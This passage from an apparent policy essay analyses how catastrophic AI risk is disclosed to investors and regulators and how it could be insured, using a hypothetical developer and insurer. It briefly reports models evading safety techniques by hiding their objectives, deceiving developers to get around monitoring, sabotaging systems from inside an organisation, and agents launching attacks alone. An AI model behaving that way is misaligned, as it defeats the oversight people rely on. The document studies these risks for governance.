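*The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) explains that information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court approved a test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that weighs both the probability of the event and its size, so a 1% chance can be material if the event is large enough. Brant's expected loss of $42 million a year is about 0.2% of the $20 billion it could pay, but many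 investors would want to know about an attack that could bankrupt it.

Three disclosure rules matter most for a risk like this:

| Disclosure | What it covers | What Brant would report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Material factors that make the investment speculative or risky | A warning that an attack through its model could cause large losses |
| Management's discussion | Known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect results materially | Probably nothing about the attack itself at 1% a year |
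| Cyber incident report | A material incident involving the company's own information systems | Nothing until after an incident |

In the second rule, the SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a standard lower than more likely than not but higher than remote. Even if the attack doesn't meet that standard, its effects on insurance might. If Crane had told Brant that next year's premium would double to $100 million, management might have to discuss the increase.

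The third rule, from 2023, requires a listed company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Much of the Brant attack could fall outside the rule. If a criminal used Brant's model to break into customers' systems but left Brant's own systems intact, the customers might have to report while Brant did not. The rule did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident to investors, because OpenAI is not a listed company.

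None of these rules requires a company to give the probability of a catastrophe. In a risk factor, a company has to explain how the risk could affect it, which it can do without estimating the probability. A company with a reliable estimate may publish it, but has good legal reasons not to.

### Why companies list so many risks

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstated or omitted something material, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a specific warning can also defeat a claim that an optimistic forecast misled investors. Congress created a separate protection for forecasts in 1995, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Companies therefore have a financial reason to include even unnecessary warnings, which cost very little, because they could lose billions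 of dollars by omitting a necessary one.

Disclosing a probability would give investors something else to challenge. If Brant put the chance of an attack at 1% a year and an attack came six months later, shareholders' lawyers would ask how Brant arrived at the figure. They might then find that the estimate's range went up to 5%.

The SEC has tried to discourage long lists of generic risks. Since 2020, it has required a summary of at most two pages when the risk factors run past 15 pages. Courts have let investors sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had happened, as in the case against Facebook over the misuse of users' data. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose past incidents, but still none to shorten the list.

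The threat of lawsuits can improve risk warnings as well as lengthen them. Nelson and Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* covers the years before and after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports in 2005. While disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. These differences shrank once every company had to disclose.

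### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) studied annual reports from the first years of compulsory risk-factor disclosure. Companies that faced more risk disclosed more, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Share prices also moved as if investors had learned something from the reports, which is evidence that risk factors are not all boilerplate.

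Bao and Datta (2014) used software to sort risk factors by topic and compared them with how much share prices moved afterward. About two-thirds of the topics had no significant effect. Some were followed by smaller price movements, perhaps because a clear description of a problem reassured investors. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen's *Lazy Prices* (2020) found that companies that substantially changed the wording of their reports later had lower returns, and that changes to the risk factors were especially informative. This suggests that most investors were slow to notice useful information in the text.

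All three studies assess warnings using share prices and other outcomes that researchers can observe within months or a few years. This method can show whether a warning about lawsuits or competition was informative, but it can't show this for a warning about an event that has never happened.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on October 26. The risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though other outlets' counts differ slightly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, puts the section at about 69,800 of 240,000 words, or 29%.

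The warning in Anthropic's SEC filing that attracted the most attention is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded than the headlines. Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside the company and to outside researchers, policymakers and others, and limits it to AI developed or run without appropriate safeguards.

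Anthropic admits that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That wording avoids presenting a past failure as hypothetical. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they behave.

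Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Anthropic may also be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, which could leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses", as the National Law Review reports. The warning is consistent with the current market, where AI-specific policies stop at around $50 million. It also helps Anthropic legally, because investors who have read it could hardly complain later that they thought the company was fully insured.

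The press accounts don't give a probability for a catastrophe, an estimate of what one would cost Anthropic, or the amount of insurance the filing says it has. Nolan reports Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate separately from the filing. By contrast, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic valued its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic could calculate that amount because it had signed the contracts.

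### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 pages of a prospectus of more than 250, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. That is at most about 15% of the document, roughly half of Anthropic's share. Moneywise reported that Elon Musk is one of the two subjects that dominate the risk factors. SpaceX warned that its plans for data centers in space rely on unproven technology and might never make commercial sense, although Musk had called the idea "a no-brainer" in January. CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* reports both statements, and the one in the prospectus was clearly more useful to an investor.

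The reported warnings about AI concern investigations and reputation. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX warned it might lose access to some markets because of inquiries into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. These harms are much less severe than the ones Anthropic describes, but SpaceX could describe them in more detail because they had already happened.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), but has not published a prospectus. In September, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that OpenAI had postponed its listing. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging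 Face incident. OpenAI disputes the allegations. A future OpenAI prospectus would probably have to discuss this lawsuit, and its accountants would have to assess whether a payment is probable.

### What the amendments and the listing changed

Anthropic amended its filing on November 2. The changes described in the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* are financial and do not concern the warnings about catastrophe. Anthropic added third-quarter results and filled in a table of contractual obligations that had been blank in five confidential amendments and the first public version.

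Investors still paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's planned range of $70 to $78, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, their first day of trading.

It would be a mistake to read that price as a verdict on the risk. Much of the warning was old news, since the press had reported on a leaked draft in September and Amodei had talked about the danger for years. A small yearly chance of ruin also has little effect on a share price. Suppose investors want a 10% return from Brant and expect its dividends to grow by 5% a year. If h is the yearly chance that the shares become worthless, then approximately:

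Share price = next year's dividend / (10% + h − 5%)

With no chance of ruin, a share is worth 20 times next year's dividend. Crane puts the chance of the attack that would bankrupt Brant at 0.05% a year, which lowers the value to 19.8 times the dividend, a fall of 1%. Brant's share price can move by more than that in a day for unrelated reasons.

The price would reflect the risk of human extinction even less, because investors would have no better investment to hold instead. Ervine (2026), in *Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, points out that nobody would be left to sue, and that investors would have more serious problems than losses in their brokerage accounts.

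The listing now requires Anthropic to publish quarterly and annual reports and to report material cyber incidents. Investors can compare each year's warnings with the previous year's, and *Lazy Prices* suggests that a change of wording could be more informative than the original 93 pages.

### Risk to investors and risk to everyone else

Some readers find Anthropic's prospectus unusually frank. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, quoted in the Associated Press report, praised US markets for making companies set out such risks clearly. In February, Ervine searched earlier company filings and found that they mentioned AI's effects on society mainly as a source of reputational harm. Anthropic went further by naming the possible end of humanity as a risk and admitting that its safeguards had failed before. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that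 companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, so the length of the list alone is weak evidence of frankness.

On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down the danger considerably in its filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. The wording of the main sentence supports him, because an investor can't tell from "concerns have been raised" whether Anthropic's management shares those concerns or how strongly.

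Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a different complaint, that Anthropic leaves out many harms to the public. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. It discusses catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. It also warns that its public statements about AI risk could be used against it in court.

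Brant's shareholders have no financial reason to care about the $80 billion of harm that Brant could not pay for after the worst attack, so a prospectus could leave it out and still be honest.

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how it could harm everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti wants the company to explain, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

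I think the two readings are compatible. Anthropic was frank about which disasters are possible but gave investors almost no information for judging how likely or costly they are. Chakravorti's statement would cover more people, but he bases it on a register of 103 AI risks drawn from investigations, court proceedings, and press and technical reports. To include the missing $80 billion, a company would also have to publish an estimate for an attack that has never happened.

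## Reporting catastrophic AI risk to safety regulators

Unlike investors, safety regulators care about all the harm an attack might cause, whoever bears it. The EU and California already require frontier developers to report on the catastrophes their models might cause, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027.

### What California requires

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that there are about five to eight such companies.

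The law's full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or commit, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

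This definition covers only some versions of the Brant attack. If an agent started the attack alone, it could qualify, but if a criminal directed the model at every step, it probably would not. The attack must also kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses, which never include a fall in share prices. The one-day version causes exactly $1 billion of harm, so it falls short of the dollar threshold. The one-week version causes $10 billion, but if nine-tenths of that were lost income and a court decided that lost income is not property, only $1 billion would count, and this version would also fall short of the dollar threshold.

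A company covered by these rules has to produce four kinds of document:

| Document | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, adds safeguards and handles incidents | The public, with a review at least once a year |
| Transparency report | For each new model, a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
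| Summary of risk from internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Incident report | What happened, when, and why it counts as a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Depending on the severity of a violation, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for it, a fiftieth of what Brant pays Crane for a year of cover.

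An insurer would like these incident reports to work like the nuclear industry's precursor reports, but California defines a critical safety incident too narrowly for that. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt. Without an injury, an incident counts only if it causes catastrophic harm or if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach, the strongest precursor of 2026, caused no reported injuries, so coverage of a similar incident would depend on whether the agents' conduct amounted to deception.

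### The EU, New York and Illinois

The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who follow the code's chapter on catastrophic risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, have to provide much more detail than any of the American laws require.

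Before a developer puts a model on the market, it sends the European AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify the decision that the risk is acceptable and give the conditions under which that justification would fail. Crane similarly lists the events after which its estimate would no longer be valid. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, and the public sees at most a summary.

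The EU code also covers more incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline even if nobody were hurt. Developers must also report patterns they find in their monitoring, which can include data on near misses.

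New York's RAISE Act copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of the act. The department also regulates New York's insurers, so it will receive both developers' summaries of catastrophic risk and insurers' reports on their potential losses.

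Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026. Its incident rules take effect in 2027, but the published framework and annual audit become compulsory only on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

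| | California | EU | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
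| Usual deadline | 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU penalty is for breaking the AI Act, since the code itself is voluntary. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it could reach $300 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the Illinois penalties, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms the deadline. New York and Illinois also have the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger.

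### From a test result to the word "low"

Suppose Brant is about to release a new model. Its report goes through five steps:

1. **Capability test.** Brant asks the model to break into 40 simulated company networks, and it succeeds in 18.
2. **Threshold.** Brant's framework calls for extra safeguards at 20 successes. The EU code also requires a safety margin, so Brant acts at 16, and the model is over that line.
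3. **Safeguards.** Brant adds monitoring, which catches 180 of 200 mock attacks.
4. **Conclusion.** Brant's managers decide that the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.
5. **Published report.** Brant summarizes the tests, the safeguards and the conclusion on its website.

With only 40 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 30% to 60%, so repeating the test could easily put the model on the other side of either threshold. It matters more that Brant could reach its conclusion without estimating how many criminals would try such an attack, how many customers it would reach or what it would cost.

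One example is the sabotage risk report Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had promised such reports because its models were getting close to its own threshold for automating AI research. It defined sabotage as a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic examined whether the model had dangerous goals, whether it could act on them unnoticed, and which safeguards would stop it. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

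Anthropic argued that the risk is "very low" but gave no yearly probability or monetary value for it. Readers can check the reasoning and disagree with a step, which is valuable, but they can't tell whether Anthropic would call a risk of 1 in 1,000 very low, or only a risk of 1 in a million.

People also read such words differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Someone could reasonably call either end of Crane's range for the Brant attack "low", although the expected loss to society is 50 times as large at one end as at the other.

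The EU code requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but lets them use a label such as "moderate", a grid of words, or a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. Developers then compare the estimates with risk tiers set in advance, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The tiers have to be measurable, but they are based mainly on the model's capabilities, so a developer can complete the process without giving a numerical probability of harm.

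### How an insurer's estimate differs

California's $1 billion threshold is one point on the horizontal axis of Crane's exceedance curve. In Crane's central figures, the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, and 30% of attacks would cost $10 billion or $100 billion, so the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1% × 30% = 0.3%. SB 53 requires Brant to say how it manages risks of that size. It does not require Brant to report the 0.3% probability, and it puts $10 billion and $100 billion attacks in the same category.

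A developer usually assesses one model at a time, whereas Crane insures everything Brant does for a year. Suppose Brant has five models on sale and each has an independent 0.2% chance of causing the attack. Brant could truthfully call the risk low in five separate reports, but Crane would be insuring a total risk of about 1%. The same problem arises across companies. If six developers each had a 1% chance of causing an attack, the chance of at least one attack during the year would be about 6%. None of the four sets of rules requires anyone to add up the developers' risks.

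The third difference is who makes the judgment. Brant chooses the test, the threshold and the safeguards, then decides whether the result is acceptable. It also earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. Crane would lose $500 million if it were too optimistic, but its estimate is only partly independent because much of its evidence comes from Brant.

Illinois's audits will narrow that gap less than one might expect from an audit, because the auditor's main task is to check whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards". An auditor could confirm that Brant tested for 20 break-ins out of 40, as it had promised, without assessing whether 20 was a sensible number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence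 Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate passed, does bar financial ties between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result. It also gives the auditor unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

### What an insurer could convert into a loss estimate

Crane could still use a good deal of what developers report:

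| What the developer reports | What Crane could estimate from it | What Crane would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test results | How much a new model raises an attacker's chance of success | The number of attackers and how often they try |
| Tests of safeguards | How often Brant's monitoring fails | How often the next safeguard fails once monitoring has failed |
| Incidents and near misses | The number of precursors | The chance that each would have become a catastrophe |
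| Intended and actual uses | Roughly which industries depend on the model | Customers' names, backups, income and policy limits |
| A conclusion of "low" risk | Almost nothing | A probability, a period and a sum of money |

The models by Murray and colleagues work from the first row. In the earlier example, 10 groups tried four times a year, and the yearly chance of an attack was 1%. If the new test results suggested that the AI model doubled an attacker's chance of success, the yearly figure would rise to about 2%. Brant's report could provide the estimate of that doubling, but the number of groups and the number of attempts would have to come from another source.

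Crane also can't use California's public records law to get incident reports or the quarterly summaries, which are exempt. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, but in anonymous and aggregated form. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Because there are only five to eight large developers, a regulator may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. Crane's simplest solution is to require copies of everything Brant sends to regulators as a condition of the policy, although Brant might refuse to share the most sensitive parts.

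### The case for numerical limits

Regulators in some other industries say how much risk is too much. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a reactor. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year at the time, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. For everyday work, the agency uses a simpler benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years.

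Aviation regulators accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They worked backward from the accident record:

1. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so each could have one-hundredth of that allowance, or one in a billion hours.

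The same method could divide a limit among AI developers. If a government would accept a 0.1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and eight developers each had five possible routes to one, an equal split would limit each route to a 1 in 40,000 chance a year. A limit such as "low" can't be divided this way, so many risks that each count as low could add up to more than the government would accept.

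A numerical estimate would also let regulators compare developers and let the public see how much risk it is being asked to accept. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system, much as physicists calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer such limits. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Companies have less reason to fear publishing a risk estimate under SB 53 than in a share prospectus, because California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

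### The case that numbers would be false precision

AI regulators have no accident record to work from, as aviation regulators did. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that a developer's annual risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 developer-years without one. Eight developers would need 3,750 years to accumulate that record, and their models change every few months.

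A limit would therefore depend on judgments, many of them made by the company with the most to gain. Brant could meet a numerical limit by understating the risk, just as Crane's actuary could to avoid a capital requirement. Officials might then argue over the estimate when they should be asking whether the emergency shutdown works. Even the NRC, which has detailed models of every operating reactor, adopted its safety goals as policy, not as requirements that each plant must prove it meets.

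Some researchers prefer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases for frontier AI, and the justification in an EU Model Report is similar. A safety case can include probabilities where the evidence supports them and leave them out elsewhere, but somebody still has to decide what "safe enough" means.

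The objection about precision is strongest when the limit falls inside the range of plausible estimates. Crane's range of 0.1% to 5% for any attack gives a range of 0.03% to 1.5% for an attack that costs more than $1 billion:

| Yearly limit for losses above $1 billion | Crane's low estimate, 0.03% | Central estimate, 0.3% | High estimate, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
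| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1 in 50 (2%) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 couldn't tell whether Brant complied. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, Brant would fail on every estimate, so a better central figure wouldn't change the result. The true risk could still lie outside Crane's range, but that result is more useful than knowing that Brant considers the risk low.

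In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a compromise in which companies would define how much risk is too much and use that to set their capability thresholds. For now, companies would base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because they can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. Brant would have to explain why it chose 20 break-ins out of 40, for example by showing that the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss stays under a stated figure if a model scores below that level.

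That is a better starting point than a binding limit, if developers must also report the estimates as ranges and explain them. The EU code already accepts ranges of probability and damage, so the AI Office could encourage developers to use them instead of a single word. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and might be able to ask for the same ranges without a new law. Its colleagues who supervise insurers could then compare Brant's estimate with Crane's.

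## Paying for losses beyond private insurance

Even if regulators and insurers agreed on the chance of a Brant attack, Crane's policy would pay no more than $500 million. After the worst version of the attack, Brant would run out of money with $80 billion of harm unpaid. Governments have faced losses like this before, from nuclear accidents and terrorism, and had to divide them among insurers, industry and taxpayers with almost no loss history to guide them.

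### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American electricity companies refused to invest in nuclear plants until someone limited what an accident could cost them. Congress did so in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. These are the amounts available for each accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress:

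| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares after the accident | $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion in total |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes to pay | Not set |

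The plant's owner takes on all liability to the public and, after a severe release, must give up most of its legal defenses. In return, the law caps what the industry pays. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which prevents disputes over silent cover.

The first layer is the most liability cover that insurers will sell for one site. It rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The second layer depends on the number of reactors and how much Congress thinks each owner can afford. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. None of these amounts is an estimate of what an accident would cost. Congress also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether to change the system and how much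 private insurance was available.

The average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the $500 million limit, compared with 9% for Crane's policy. Nuclear insurers have decades of claims to learn from, and they share the risk through a pool, so each can use the same capital to back other business. If they had to set aside the full limit for each site, as Crane does for Brant, the capital alone would cost $40 million a year.

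The largest payout so far followed the Three Mile Island accident, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how reliably the owners of 95 reactors would pay for an accident at another owner's reactor.

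### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear companies don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of compensation, probably faster than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and colleagues add that the system has earned the government modest net revenue. But that is weak evidence against a subsidy, because an insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster will still make money until the disaster happens.

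The Congressional Research Service describes both sides without estimating the subsidy, but a rough calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Fukushima cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. If one accident at a US reactor cost $90 billion, the industry would pay $16.3 billion and leave $73.7 billion to victims or taxpayers, so:

Yearly subsidy per reactor = chance of such an accident × $73.7 billion

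The subsidy is about $0.7 million, less than the average premium, if the rate of large releases is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the highest that typical nuclear models gave. It is about $15 million if the rate is 1 in 5,000, which is closer to the worldwide record. That record includes Chernobyl, where the reactor was a Soviet design, so it probably overstates the American risk. The size of the overstatement can't be estimated from the US record, which contains no accident of this kind.

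The result also depends on how the law counts accidents. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one site failed, as at Fukushima, the owners would owe the second layer three times and the cap would be $47.8 billion. That would still leave about $42 billion of a $90 billion loss unpaid.

### Terrorism after September 11

Britain set up a reinsurer called Pool Re in 1993, after the Provisional IRA's bombing campaign led insurers to withdraw terrorism cover. US insurers did the same after the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 the US passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The act created a backstop, a government commitment to pay losses above what private insurance covers.

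Congress renewed the act in 2019 on these terms:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify the attack as terrorism |
| Trigger | Insured losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million in a year |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines |
| Federal share | The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible |
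| Cap | The program covers up to $100 billion of insured losses a year |
| Expiry | December 31, 2027 |

Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in premiums loses $700 million in an attack that passes the trigger. It pays its $200 million deductible plus 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance. After an attack, it can recover what it paid through a surcharge on commercial policies, a process called recoupment. If total insured losses are below a threshold based on insurers' combined deductibles, the Treasury must collect 140% of what it paid. For larger losses, the required amount is smaller or zero, but the Treasury may choose to collect more.

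Congress had little to guide its choice of original terms, so it started with generous ones and gradually shifted losses back to insurers. In 2003, the deductible was 7% of premiums and the federal share was 90%. The gradual shift let Congress see whether insurers would stay in the market as their share grew. But the Treasury certified no attack in the program's first two decades, so that period showed what terms insurers would accept, but not whether those terms suit a real catastrophe.

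The program does little to reward prevention. Everyone with a covered commercial policy pays the surcharge, no matter how well they protected their buildings, and insurers get their federal cover for free. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful.

The program applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies, but it probably wouldn't cover the Brant attack. The act defines terrorism as an attack by people trying to coerce the public or influence the government. An attack by criminals who only wanted money would not meet that definition, and neither would one that an AI agent started alone.

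### Mutuals and compulsory pools

Companies can also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, who share the losses and get back any surplus. US nuclear plants must carry $1.06 billion in insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged site, and the only current provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of nuclear plant owners.

Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Members understand the technology, and each has a reason to press the others to be careful. A mutual can also fund safety research that a competitive insurer might avoid because a rival could copy the results and charge less.

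A mutual could also make cover cheaper. Suppose Brant needs a $2 billion policy and has a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If the insurer has to hold $2 billion of capital just for Brant, the premium before expenses is $20 million + 8% × $2 billion = $180 million. Suppose instead that five such developers form a mutual and their risks are independent. The chance of two claims in one year is about 0.1%, so $2 billion of capital is enough for all five in at least 199 years out of 200. Each developer pays $20 million + $160 million / 5 = $52 million.

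If one method of attack worked on all five developers' models, the mutual could owe $10 billion in a single year and the saving would disappear. Even without a shared weakness, the other four might lose customers after a disaster at one developer, just when they had to pay for it.

Another problem is that a mutual covering a whole industry might prefer modest safety standards. In an ordinary negligence case, a court compares a company's precautions with those of its industry, so higher standards would make the mutual's members easier to sue. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

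If companies won't form a mutual, a government can make insurers share the risk through a compulsory pool. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and probably to invest less in prevention. Still, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of Price-Anderson coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Effect on prevention |
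|---|---|---|
| Mutual | The companies that own it | Members police one another, but may resist higher standards |
| Compulsory pool | Insurers | Insurers have a reason to inspect and to charge careless companies more |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Little, unless the yearly payment depends on safety |
| Industry fund paid for by a flat tax | Everyone who pays the tax | Almost none, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate |
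| Government backstop | Taxpayers | Weak, unless the government charges for risk or sets safety conditions |

### Bonds on extreme AI risk

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds like the existing cyber ones. The developer would pay investors a yearly amount, which Reti and Weil estimate like this:

Yearly payment = expected loss + expected loss × risk multiple = 2% + 2% × (4 to 6) = 10% to 14%

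The multiple is based on past catastrophe bonds, which had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher values for unfamiliar risks. The 2% is their own assumption. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent safety index. With $100 million of bonds, moving from the worst price to the best would save Brant $4 million a year. That saving alone would not be enough for Brant to buy the $30 million safeguard from the economic appraisal, though it might pay for a smaller improvement.

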